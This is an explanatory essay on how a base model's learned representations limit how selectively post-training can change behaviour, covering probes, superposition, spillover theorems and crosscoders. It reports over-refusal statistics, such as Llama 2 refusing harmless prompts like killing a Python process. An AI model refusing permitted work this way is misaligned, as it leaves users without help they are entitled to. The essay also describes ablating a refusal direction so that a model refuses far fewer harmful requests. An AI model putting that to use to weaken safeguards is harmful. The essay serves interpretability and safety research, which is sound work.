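# How the Representations a Language Model Learns in Pretraining Limit What Later Training Can Distinguish

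## What it means for a model to have or lack a distinction

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its developers train it in two phases. During pretraining, the network processes a very large body of text while an algorithm adjusts its billions of numerical weights to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. During post-training, which covers all later training, the developers adjust the same weights again, usually with far less data, until the model answers questions, follows instructions and declines certain requests. Some developers also end pretraining with midtraining, a stage that uses a smaller amount of selected text, such as mathematics.

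To predict text well, a network must respond differently to different inputs. Pretraining therefore builds many distinctions into the weights, such as those between French and Spanish or between a recipe and a court judgment. It may build others only roughly, or not at all. Post-training starts from these weights, and researchers disagree about how much the distinctions in them limit its ability to change the model's behavior precisely.

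Suppose a developer wants to train a model to refuse to help poison people but still help poison rats. The two kinds of request use most of the same words. Selectivity is the degree to which training changes behaviour on the intended inputs and leaves other behaviour alone. If the trained model also refuses to help poison rats, that is spillover, a change on inputs the training was not meant to affect.

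This developer can post-train the model in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues, such as a question about murder followed by a refusal. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers to the same question, with one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and a scoring system rewards the good ones.

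Poor selectivity was a familiar fault of early chat models. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), several models released in 2023 refused innocent questions over single words such as "kill", which programmers use for stopping a program; such refusals have since become less common. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measured the fault with 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and 200 harmful counterparts made by minimal edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". One group of harmless prompts resembles the rats example, because the verb keeps its violent sense and only the target makes the request harmless, as in gutting a fish. Meta's Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of all the harmless prompts and 40% of that group.

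Llama 2's refusal figures come from tests with Meta's original system prompt, a standing instruction placed before each conversation. When Röttger and colleagues removed it, the same weights refused 14% of the harmless prompts and 8% of the group with harmless targets. Evidently, the weights already contained much of what the model needed to tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, reached a similar result by changing the training data. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with refusals, and varied only the form of the refusals. When each refusal opened with a stock apology and then gave a reason, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of the harmless XSTest prompts. It refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, just as it refused to explain how to blow up a house. Compliance rose to 71% when they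 deleted the apology and kept the reason, and to 80% when the reasons named the requested act. Compliance with two sets of harmful requests stayed between 2% and 6%. The base model was the same each time, so a gap in its pretraining cannot explain why it complied with only 39% of the harmless prompts in the first case.

### Activations, features and the tools for reading them

To find out whether a model has a distinction, researchers have to look at more than its answers. The model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through several dozen layers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that each layer computes an internal state for every position in the sequence, and that the state at one position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The model produces its answer from the final layer's state at the last position.

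Each state is a list of numbers called activations (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B) that represents the input at that layer and position. The state after layer ℓ is the state after layer ℓ−1 plus whatever layer ℓ computes (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), so later layers can still use what earlier layers added.

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and many properties of the input correspond to directions in that space, called feature directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) repeats the classic example, which uses vectors that represent single words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen". The subtraction and addition move the point along a gender direction. The hypothesis that all properties correspond to directions is probably false. Barez and colleagues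 list several counterexamples and regard linear directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations. In the rat example, they would collect a few hundred requests about poison, record the activations h at one layer, and fit a direction w and a threshold b so that w·h + b is positive when the target is human and negative otherwise. The probe's accuracy on new requests measures how separable the two kinds of request are.

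Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations while it runs, or by removing the part of the activations that lies along that direction. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, computed a refusal direction for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests it answered from its average activations on harmful requests it refused. Removing that direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%.

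Side effects are likely wherever two feature directions overlap. Some overlap is to be expected, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, and text has far more properties than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues produced this effect in very small networks that had to pass five features through two dimensions and then recover them. When most features were active at once, the network kept only the two most important, but when each was rarely active, it stored all five in directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

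The five features interfere with one another because their spokes are only 72 degrees apart. A feature active at strength 1 also reads as 0.31 (the cosine of the angle) along each neighbouring spoke, and as −0.81 along the two spokes farther round. The network removes negative values at its output, and a small threshold removes much of the remaining interference. This works as long as few features are active together. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

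*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a measure called entanglement and studies how the make-up of the training text affects it. A feature's entanglement is the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's direction. For each spoke of the pentagon, it is 0.81. When entanglement is high, moving activations along one feature's direction also moves them along another's, so editing one feature disturbs the other.

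Li and colleagues also give a lower bound on the highest entanglement among N features in M dimensions, √((N−M)/((N−1)M)). The bound is 0.43 for twelve features in four dimensions and about 0.016 for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. In a model of realistic size, a shortage of dimensions alone therefore forces only slight overlap. A large overlap between two features needs further explanation, such as how often or how distinctly they appeared in the training text.

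A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network used to separate the features mixed together in a model's activations. It learns a long dictionary of directions, one for each feature, and rebuilds each list of activations from a few of them. Its training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the active features. For a sentence about a mousetrap, the active features might include one for rodents and one for household tools. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) used this method to extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic.

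### Four ways of missing a distinction

When a model treats a request about rat poison like a request about murder, the error may occur at any of four points between the request and the answer.

A model may lack a distinction because its input doesn't contain it. "Which poisons have no taste?" could come from a farmer or a murderer, and no amount of training on such questions will let a model tell who is asking. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, whose safety training taught it to judge the user's intent, gave full calculations for igniting a firework compound when the request read like a technical exercise. It refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information.

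To fix this, OpenAI stopped relying on the distinction. For GPT-5, it scored each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and used the product as the reward. A plainly dangerous answer gets no reward, whoever asked. Not every inconsistency of this sort comes from the input, though. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which tests models on matched requests that state different intents for the same task, found that models switched behaviour after minor paraphrases. A paraphrase leaves the purpose of a request as clear or unclear as it was before, so the cause of those switches must be inside the model.

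A base model's activations may not encode the distinction. They will rarely be identical for two cases, since different tokens such as "rats" and "husband" produce different activations, but they may lack a difference that holds for the whole class and would allow an unfamiliar case (voles, or a lodger) to be classified correctly. A model without that difference could still memorise a list of animals.

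A third possibility is that the activations encode the distinction in a form that is hard to read or that overlaps with something else. Maskey and colleagues found such overlap when they compared proper refusals with mistaken ones, such as declining to translate a sentence because it mentions a weapon. The two refusal directions had a cosine of at most about 0.41. At that angle, removing one direction from the other takes away only 17% of the other's squared length. Accordingly, removing the direction for proper refusals in their tests suppressed those refusals more than the mistaken ones, which is the opposite of what a developer would want.

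Difficulty of reading is a separate matter from overlap. Take the truth of negated sentences, and suppose that a model's activations had one direction for whether the underlying claim holds and another for whether the sentence is free of "not". "Paris is in France" scores 1 and 1, and "Paris is not in Japan" scores 0 and 0; both are true. The false sentences "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is in Japan" score 1 and 0, and 0 and 1. No linear probe can sort these four. It would have to give positive totals to (1,1) and (0,0) and negative totals to the other two, yet each pair adds up to the same sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. The information is complete, and a reader with one more layer of computation would get every case right. (Real models seem to do this computation themselves: Laubrock's linear probes read the truth of negated statements at or near the ceiling.)

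Finally, the activations may encode the distinction clearly without the model using it in its answer. The problem is then in the readout, which is how a model turns what it represents into an answer. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, gave eight pretrained models technical drawings written as text and asked which of eight relations, such as "parallel" or "tangent", held between two shapes. Linear probes scored 0.68 to 0.73, while the models' own answers scored 0.03 to 0.34, where chance is 0.125 and a perfect score is 1. One model gave the same answer 99.8% of the time.

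### What a probe can establish

A probe's only input is the model's activations, so if it classifies new inputs correctly, the activations must encode the distinction. But the rest of the network may not use the direction the probe found, so a successful probe doesn't guarantee that the model's behavior will reflect the distinction.

A successful probe shows only that the model has the distinction that the test inputs isolate. Maskey and colleagues trained a probe to tell requests that led to proper refusals from requests that led to mistaken ones, and it was almost perfect from the first layer on. They were suspicious of this result because the two groups came from different datasets and used different words, so the probe may have picked up vocabulary rather than anything to do with refusal. Similarly, if every request about a person mentioned a spouse, a probe for human targets could be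 detecting only mentions of spouses.

There is an older worry, which concerns who does the work. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that if a representation preserves its input completely, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task at all from it. They tested this on ELMo, a language network of that period. One task was to name the part of speech of each word. In the control task each word had a tag drawn at random, the same wherever the word occurred, which a probe could only memorise. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on parts of speech was weak evidence about ELMo. (Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores "selectivity"; theirs is a property of probes and has nothing to do with the selectivity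 of training.)

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the remedy, arguing that random tags create an artificial task in which "love" must always be a noun or always a verb.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that a pure memoriser would perform best on such a task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule scores badly on this measure even if it ends up accurate. The measure shows how easily a distinction can be read from the activations as a matter of degree, which suits the question of how much training the distinction requires.

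A good probe score also doesn't show that pretraining supplied the information. Liang and colleagues ran their probes on untrained, randomly weighted copies of the same networks. In a second task, judging whether a whole drawing had too few constraints, too many or just enough, probes scored 0.68 to 0.69 on the untrained copies and 0.72 to 0.74 on the pretrained models.

A probe's failure is even harder to interpret. A failed linear probe shows that a distinction is not available along a single direction at the layer tested, but the distinction may still be present in a less convenient form or at another layer. When Liang and colleagues applied a linear classifier directly to the coordinates of the shapes, it scored 0.37 on the relations between them. Decision trees, which can combine numbers in nonlinear ways, reached about 0.70 on the same coordinates. A researcher with only the linear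 result might have concluded that the coordinates contained little information about the relations.

### Three versions of the thesis

The claim that pretraining limits post-training can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The hard-limit version holds that post-training cannot use a distinction the base model lacks. On this view, if the base model had no general separation between people and vermin, no number of added examples would teach it more than a memorised list. But fine-tuning adjusts the same weights as pretraining, by much the same procedure, so a long enough run could presumably teach whatever more pretraining would have taught. The hard-limit version is most credible as a claim about the amounts of data developers use in practice, which makes it close to the cost version.

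One version of the claim is that post-training can supply or sharpen a missing distinction, but needs more data or larger changes to the weights to do so. The results on the drawings offer some support. With 400 labelled examples, probes on the activations of three pretrained models scored 0.61 to 0.63, while decision trees on the raw numbers scored at most 0.48, so pretraining had made the relations easier to learn. Fine-tuning the models on the same 400 examples raised the scores of their own answers from between 0.09 and 0.14 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Liang and colleagues caution that such training can change the representation as well as the readout, so the improvement does not show whether the original problem was in the representation or the readout.

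According to the default version, when training examples fit several rules, the base model's representations determine which rule the model learns. For example, a set of refusals to help poison people, with no examples about rats, fits both "refuse to help harm people" and "refuse whenever poison comes up". The default version could be true even if the other two were false, because a base model may encode both rules well and still favour one.

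Kim and Kim's experiment only partly addresses whether a model's representations determine which rule it learns. A stock apology repeated after every harmful request fits any rule based on something those requests have in common, including alarming words, while a reason that names the act fits fewer rules. The developer can therefore narrow the possible rules by writing better examples. But Kim and Kim compared different examples on the same base model. Testing whether representations determine the rule requires using the same examples on base models with different pretraining. That is expensive, and most researchers who have done it worked with models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

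## What the mathematics of fine-tuning implies

Part of the question can be answered without a pretraining run. In a simple enough model, a few lines of algebra show how much changing one behaviour must disturb another, and what it takes to prevent this.

A linear model gives each input x the output θ·x, where θ is the list of weights. Let x₁ and x₂ be two inputs of length 1 with cosine similarity c. In the poison example, x₁ could represent a request about a person, x₂ a request about a rat, and the output how strongly the model tends to refuse. The developer wants to raise the output on x₁ by 1 without changing the output on x₂.

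An update Δ to the weights changes the output on any input x by Δ·x. The shortest update that raises the output on x₁ by 1 is x₁ itself, and it raises the output on x₂ by x₁·x₂ = c. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, arrives at exactly this update when x₁ is the only example, because each step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and that direction always lies along x₁. With c = 0.8, the output on the request about rats changes by 80% of the amount intended for the request about people.

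A selective update must satisfy Δ·x₁ = 1 and Δ·x₂ = 0. The shortest such update is (x₁ − c x₂)/(1 − c²). Its length is 1/√(1 − c²), which is 1.67 for c = 0.8 and 7.09 for c = 0.99. A selective update exists for any c between 0 and 1, but not at c = 1, where the two inputs coincide.

The longer update can also cause large changes on other inputs. At c = 0.99 the selective update is about 50.25x₁ − 49.75x₂, and its two large terms cancel on x₂ but not necessarily elsewhere. On a third input, with a cosine of 0.52 to x₁ and 0.50 to x₂, the output changes by 1.26, which is more than the developer wanted on x₁. Training also takes longer. Given both examples, gradient descent first raises both outputs to about 0.5 and then separates them. At c = 0.99 the separation runs 199 times more slowly than the initial rise (9 times at c = 0.8), so a developer who stops early gets a model that has barely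 begun to separate the two.

Overlap makes a selective update longer, but not impossible. Gradient descent finds the selective update only if the training set includes x₂ together with the output it should keep, because nothing in the example x₁ favours that update over the shorter one.

The same arithmetic applies to many stored facts at once when researchers edit facts in a language model, for example to change its answer to who is prime minister of the United Kingdom. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach, which treats one weight matrix as a memory that maps a key (the activations for the subject) to a value (the attribute). The approach picks the update that minimises the squared error on the new facts plus a penalty for changing the outputs on a sample of old ones.

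Under that approach, a single edit achieves only a fraction E/(1 + E) of the intended change, where E is what Liu and colleagues call the edit's editability. E is low when the edit's key points in a direction that many stored keys share. If the key has length 1, the penalty has weight 1, and the squares of the stored keys' components along that direction add up to λ, then E is 1/λ. The edit therefore achieves half the intended change when λ is 1 and a tenth when λ is 9. Weakening the penalty brings the edit closer to the intended change but disturbs the old facts more. Liu and colleagues' method weakens it only for the hard edits and forbids any change along the directions that stored keys share most. On three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the method kept both new and old facts largely intact through 10,000 successive edits, while each earlier method collapsed or degraded badly in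 at least one setting tested.

### From inputs to gradients

A neural network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, but it is approximately linear for small enough weight changes. The Jacobian, J_x, gives the rate at which the output on x changes with each weight. For a model with a single output number, this is the gradient. A small update Δ changes the output on x by about J_xΔ. The Jacobian therefore plays the role that the input plays in a linear model, and spillover between two inputs depends on how much their gradients overlap, regardless of how similar the inputs look to a reader.

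These gradients depend on pretraining because they are computed on the base model. For one weight matrix at one position in the text, the dot product of two inputs' gradients equals the dot product of the activations entering the matrix, multiplied by the dot product of the error signals propagated back from the output. Overlapping feature directions, of the kind Li and colleagues studied in a toy transformer, can therefore increase the overlap between gradients. However, two inputs with similar activations can still have different gradients if later layers treat them differently.

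### A lower bound on spillover

*Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta et al., 2026) proves a formal version of this idea. In its setup, a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on m examples without meaning to change the model's outputs on a separate population of inputs. The paper measures spillover as half the mean squared change in the model's outputs over that population.

The fine-tuning tangent space is the set of all updates that are linear combinations of the gradients at the m examples. If x₁ is the only example, this space is the line through x₁. The population tangent kernel, K, is the average of J_xᵀJ_x over the off-target population. For an update v of length 1, vᵀKv is, to a first approximation, the mean squared change that v causes in the off-target outputs. The tangent-space overlap, γ, is defined so that γ² is the smallest value of vᵀKv among all updates of length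 1 in the tangent space. If γ is large, every update that the fine-tuning examples can produce disturbs the off-target population.

Let r be the list of the model's initial errors on the fine-tuning examples, and σ the most that an update of length 1 can change the outputs on those examples. Awasthi and colleagues prove that after training

spillover ≥ C(γ‖r‖/σ)²,

where C is a fixed constant and the model's outputs are on their ordinary scale.

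The proof is short for a linear model. Every step of gradient descent is a combination of the examples' gradients, so the total update stays in the tangent space. Removing errors of total size ‖r‖ takes an update of length at least ‖r‖/σ. Each unit of that length changes the off-target outputs by at least γ in root mean square, so the total change is at least γ‖r‖/σ, which gives the bound. In the two-input example, γ is c and both ‖r‖ and σ are 1, so the mean squared change is at least c². For c = 0.8 this is 0.64, which equals the change that occurred.

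In a non-linear network, the gradients change direction as the weights change, so the outputs no longer change in proportion to the update. Awasthi and colleagues show that the update's component outside the original tangent space and the error of the linear approximation both grow only with the square of the initial error, so neither can cancel the spillover if the edit is small enough.

Theorists normally explain why fine-tuning works well by noting that it moves the weights only slightly. This small movement also limits what fine-tuning can teach the model to distinguish, because it keeps the model close to the tangent space at its pretrained weights. A penalty on movement limits the length of the update but leaves its available directions mostly unchanged.

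Awasthi and colleagues tested this on small models with synthetic data. They drew two populations of inputs, A and B, each lying near its own 6-dimensional subspace of an 80-dimensional space, and varied how many of the six directions the subspaces shared. They pretrained on both populations, changed the target outputs for 32 examples from A, fine-tuned on those examples, and measured the change on B, called spillover. As the number of shared directions rose from zero to six, spillover rose from 0.003 to 0.156 in a linear model and from 0.006 to 0.149 in a model with one attention layer (the component that lets one position draw on others) and a small network on top. In a version with 100 examples, a penalty on the size of the updates made them substantially smaller, but spillover remained large wherever the overlap was large.

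A second test was meant to rule out the idea that spillover affects whatever lies nearest to the fine-tuning data. B had the same centre as A but a wider spread, and spillover grew as B's points moved farther away. This result is weaker than it looks because, in a linear model, a longer input vector multiplies the effect of any change in the weights, so we would expect larger effects on more distant points.

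*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* (2026) reports that, across several sizes and kinds of model, models whose weights moved a similar distance during training on a narrow task lost different amounts of broad ability. Many stabilising techniques slowed the loss but did not change how much ability a model lost for a given gain on the task. Losing less ability for the same gain required changing the direction of the updates.

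It is unclear how much of this applies to commercial language models. The theorem assumes a squared-error objective, which standard forms of post-training do not usually use. It also assumes few examples and small weight changes, and the experiments covered only linear and simple non-linear models. Awasthi and colleagues offer the theorem as a plausible explanation of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples makes a model broadly harmful, but they say confirming this would require a detailed study of real language models.

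Because γ measures the least disturbing direction available, adding a training example can only lower γ or leave it unchanged. In the two-input example, suppose a developer adds x₂ to the training set with its old output as the target. The tangent space becomes the whole plane spanned by x₁ and x₂, which contains a direction at right angles to x₂, so γ falls to zero and the bound disappears. Spillover is therefore unavoidable, in the theorem's sense, for a developer who trains only on the behaviour to be changed, but the theorem places no such limit on one who also supplies enough examples of what must stay the same.

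### When language models are close to the linear case

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether the linear approximation describes real fine-tuning. They required that the change in the model's outputs match the linear prediction and that the gradients stay roughly as they were before training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, an early language model that fills in blanked-out words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Eight tasks consistently met both conditions, by thresholds the researchers set by hand. One threshold was lenient, since the linear model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

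The wording of the task strongly affected how closely the linear method matched ordinary fine-tuning. In a sentiment task, the researchers could attach a new classifier, first trained on the task with the rest of the network frozen, or they could append "It was" to a review and have the model choose between "great" and "terrible". On some tasks the linear method trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points with the new classifier but by only 3 with the prompt. Malladi and colleagues argue theoretically that if the prompt turns the task into something the pretrained model can nearly do already, the initial errors are small and the weights need to change only a little. Five tasks consistently failed to meet the conditions. For one of them, classifying questions by type, the prompt was just a colon, and with 16 examples per class the linear method reached 56% accuracy against 80% for fine-tuning.

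The linear regime is thus most likely where post-training mainly draws out what the base model can already do, and least likely where it has to teach something new. Later theory is consistent with this. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values and derive a limit on how far the trained model can drift from its linear approximation. Larger initial errors and longer training loosen the limit. Without the penalty, their bound on how far the weights move keeps growing as training continues. They also note that ordinary fine-tuning does not always behave linearly, and that too strong a penalty can hurt performance on the new task.

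A brief fine-tuning run on a few dozen examples may therefore come close to meeting the spillover theorem's assumptions, but the theorem does not cover a full post-training programme with many examples and several stages.

### Which rule the network picks

The default version of the thesis concerns training examples that fit several rules at once. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) work out which of these rules a model learns, for a kind of model simple enough to solve exactly.

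A diagonal linear network computes β·x, as a linear model does, but builds each weight in β from products of two trained numbers, one in each layer. The gradient for one number is proportional to the other, so the network learns a feature faster when that feature's numbers are already large. Anguita and colleagues train such a network on one task, reset its output to zero, and train it on a second task. After the reset, pretraining can affect the outcome only through the sizes of the first-layer numbers.

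The central theorem shows that, of all the sets of weights β that fit the fine-tuning data perfectly, the network reaches the one with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for using a feature can depend on how strongly pretraining used it. The form of the penalty depends on how large the weights were before pretraining, the balance between the layers, and the size to which the second layer's weights are reset before fine-tuning. Researchers call training "lazy" when it leaves the features nearly fixed and "rich" when it changes them.

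| Regime | What the fine-tuned weights minimise | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | Sum of the absolute weights, which favours using few features | New task uses features that pretraining did not |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Sum of the squared weights, each divided by the feature's pretrained strength | New task uses the same features as pretraining |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Sum of the squared weights | None of the three kinds of task compared |
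| Rich, dependent on pretraining | A compromise that favours both few features and pretrained ones | New task uses some of the pretrained features |

In the poison example, suppose every refusal in the fine-tuning data involves both a mention of poison and a human target. The data then require the two features' weights to sum to 1 but don't determine the split. Suppose pretraining gave the mention of poison a strength of 4 and the human target a strength of 1. In the lazy regime that depends on pretraining, fine-tuning gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so a request about rat poison, which has no human target, gets 80% of a full refusal. If the pretrained strengths were swapped, the same fine-tuning data would give it 20%. In the lazy regime that doesn't depend on pretraining, both weights are 0.5.

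Anguita and colleagues also prove that no setting allows a network both to reuse its pretrained features as fully as possible and to be as selective as possible about which features it uses. The compromise regime achieves some of each. It suits tasks that need only a few of the pretrained features, as much post-training seems to.

Experiments on ResNet-18, an image classifier, tested the predictions. The network was pretrained on 98 of the 100 classes in a standard image dataset and fine-tuned on the other two, with fifty random choices of the pair. As predicted, smaller initial weights in the early layers improved accuracy on the new classes, and larger initial weights throughout the network reduced it. The ranking of individual settings was not always consistent. Fine-tuning also compressed the final layer's representation while keeping it aligned with the pretrained one, as predicted for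 the compromise regime.

The theory is good but narrow support for the default version. It shows that pretraining can decide between rules that fit the data equally well, and it quantifies the effect. Just as clearly, pretraining does not affect the choice under some initial settings. Real networks are non-linear, the ResNet experiments did not control how many features the tasks shared, and the only transformers in the study learned modular arithmetic, so we can't determine from these results which regime a large language model is in.

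### Features that pretraining may drop

A diagonal linear network keeps a separate weight for every feature, so pretraining can leave a feature weak but can't remove it. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, argue that ordinary deep networks may never learn some features at all, because their training favours solutions that use few features. Once a network has one feature that reduces the error, a second with much the same information reduces it little further, so the network may not learn the second even if a later task depends on it.

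The counterexample has two possible features and four kinds of input. The positive examples have feature values (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the negative ones have (0, 1) and (0, −1). Four subtasks each use three of these points, and the pretraining data mix all four subtasks. No straight line separates the positive points from the negative ones, so the best linear classifier misclassifies whichever point is rarest. If that point is (−1, 0), the first feature is enough to classify the other three, because the positive point scores 1 on it and the negative points score 0. A network biased toward using few features therefore drops the second.

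Now the developer fine-tunes on a subset of the pretraining data made up of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The second feature would have separated the positive examples from the negative one. On the first feature, the negative example is at 0 and the positive examples are at 1 and −1, so no threshold can separate them and the network fails at the task.

This depends heavily on the readout being linear. A classifier that could square the first feature would get 1 for every positive point and 0 for every negative one, so it would solve all four subtasks. Yang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning barely moves the weights, so it too can only form linear combinations, here of the gradients that make up the tangent space. They assume that the same arrangement can occur among those gradients. The assumption is reasonable for short fine-tuning on little data, but experiments by Malladi and colleagues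 show that it doesn't always hold.

The evidence from trained networks is more persuasive than the toy example. Yang and colleagues compared one image classifier, trained on ImageNet for 450,000 steps, with five copies, each trained for 80,000 steps from different random starting weights. They joined the five copies' features into one list. On ImageNet, the two approaches scored almost the same, with 78.4% for the single network and 77.8% for the five together. When the researchers froze the features and trained a new linear classifier to identify species of plants and animals, the single network scored 33.7% and the five together 46.2%.

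Size alone is unlikely to explain this gain, although the longer list of features could account for part of it by giving the new classifier more inputs. In an earlier experiment by Zhang and Bottou, which the paper reviews, four joined copies scored 46.6% on the species task, whereas one larger network with about as many weights as the four combined scored 37.3%, slightly below the original small network. Evidently each copy had learned different features that were about equally good for ImageNet, and a single run kept only some of them.

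These were image classifiers trained to assign one label to each picture. Predicting the next word of every kind of text requires much more of a network, so fewer features plausibly go missing, though these experiments can't show that. The experiments also retrained only the last layer and kept the rest of the network frozen. Training the whole network on enough data might recover a feature that was absent under those conditions.

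### Different inputs almost always stay different

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability 1, a standard transformer language model is injective, meaning that it gives any two different prompts different activations at the last position of its final layer. Language models would therefore almost never lack a distinction if lacking one meant producing identical activations for two different texts.

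The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' final activations as a function of the model's weights. The operations in a transformer are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, and so is this distance. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the distance is not zero everywhere by constructing weights that give the two prompts different final activations. For instance, they set an attention head so that the last position copies information from the first word where the prompts differ.

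Random initial weights therefore avoid collisions. Any finite number of training steps also keeps the weights out of the thin set, because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it, except on another set of measure zero. The result holds for all prompts together, since a finite vocabulary and maximum input length allow only finitely many prompts. Exceptions come from artificial choices, such as giving two words exactly the same initial vector, or from rounding the weights.

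Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions, in which different prompts produce identical activations. They compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in each of several models and found no collisions. They found none after compressing the weights to 4 bits each, either. Their algorithm recovered all 100 test prompts word for word using the activations at every position of a single layer of GPT-2 Small. They conclude that when a probe fails to find information, the activations still contain it.

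Taken literally, the hard-limit version is therefore false for distinctions that the text contains. For any way of sorting the possible prompts into two classes, some function of the final activations produces that sorting. The final activations for a request about voles will always differ from those for a request about a lodger, and enough further training could in principle teach the model to use that difference.

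But the theorem also shows that an untrained transformer, with random weights, gives different prompts different representations, so injectivity can't be what pretraining contributes. Injectivity also doesn't guarantee that the differences follow a pattern that carries over to new cases, or that they are large. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. In the two-input example, injectivity rules out c = 1 but allows c = 0.9999, where the selective update has a length of 70.7.

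Injectivity also doesn't rule out the losses that Yang and colleagues describe. In their toy example, the linear classifier fails even though the first feature alone determines every label. A developer with a few hundred examples and a short training run may face the same difficulty in a language model, so the hard-limit version still holds as a claim about what a given amount of data and training can achieve. It holds without qualification only where the input itself lacks the distinction, as when a farmer and a murderer might ask the same question about tasteless poisons.

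## Comparing the features of base and post-trained models

Many developers release both a base model and the chat model they made from it. The two have the same layers and the same number of activations, so researchers can run the same text through both and check which of the base model's features remain after post-training. Most of these features should remain if post-training mostly keeps the weights close to their pretrained values, as the mathematics of short fine-tuning suggests.

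The simplest method is to take a direction from one model and test it in the other. Researchers usually compute the direction as a difference in means, for example the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. They can then measure the cosine between the two models' directions, use the base model's direction as a probe on the chat model's activations, or steer the chat model with that direction. Steering is the most demanding test because it succeeds only if the chat model still uses the direction.

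Such tests cover only the features a researcher thinks to look for. A sparse autoencoder trained on the base model gives a broader check, since its dictionary contains tens of thousands of directions. If that dictionary reconstructs the chat model's activations nearly as well as the base model's, the chat model still largely uses the base model's features. A crosscoder, a more recent tool, learns a single dictionary for both models.

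In early comparisons, Jain and colleagues (2023) and Prakash and colleagues (2024), among others, hypothesised that fine-tuning mainly shifts and repurposes abilities the model already has. Lee and colleagues (2024) also found signs of reuse when they examined how preference optimisation makes a model less toxic. The vectors that promote toxic text remained, and the model had learned offsets, spread over the network, that bypassed them. Much of this early work studied a single mechanism or a toy model, so it was unclear how far the result extends to ordinary chat training.

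### What a crosscoder counts as new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a crosscoder takes the base and chat models' activations on the same text and produces one list of feature strengths. Feature j has a single strength fⱼ but two directions, one for each model. To rebuild the base model's activations, the crosscoder multiplies each strength by the feature's base direction and adds up the results. It rebuilds the chat model's activations the same way, using the chat directions.

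A feature that contributes nothing to one model should end up with a direction of length zero there. Lindsey and colleagues (2024), who introduced crosscoders, therefore measured how far a feature belongs to both models by comparing the two lengths:

Δⱼ = ½ (1 + (‖dⱼ chat‖ − ‖dⱼ base‖) / max(‖dⱼ chat‖, ‖dⱼ base‖))

The measure, Δ, is 0 for a feature found only in the base model, 0.5 for one with equal lengths in both models, and 1 for one found only in the chat model. Minder and colleagues call a feature shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if Δ is above 0.9. A feature with a chat length of 1 and a base length of 0.1 has a Δ of 0.95, so it counts as chat-only. Because the formula uses only lengths, a feature whose direction changed during post-training can still count as shared.

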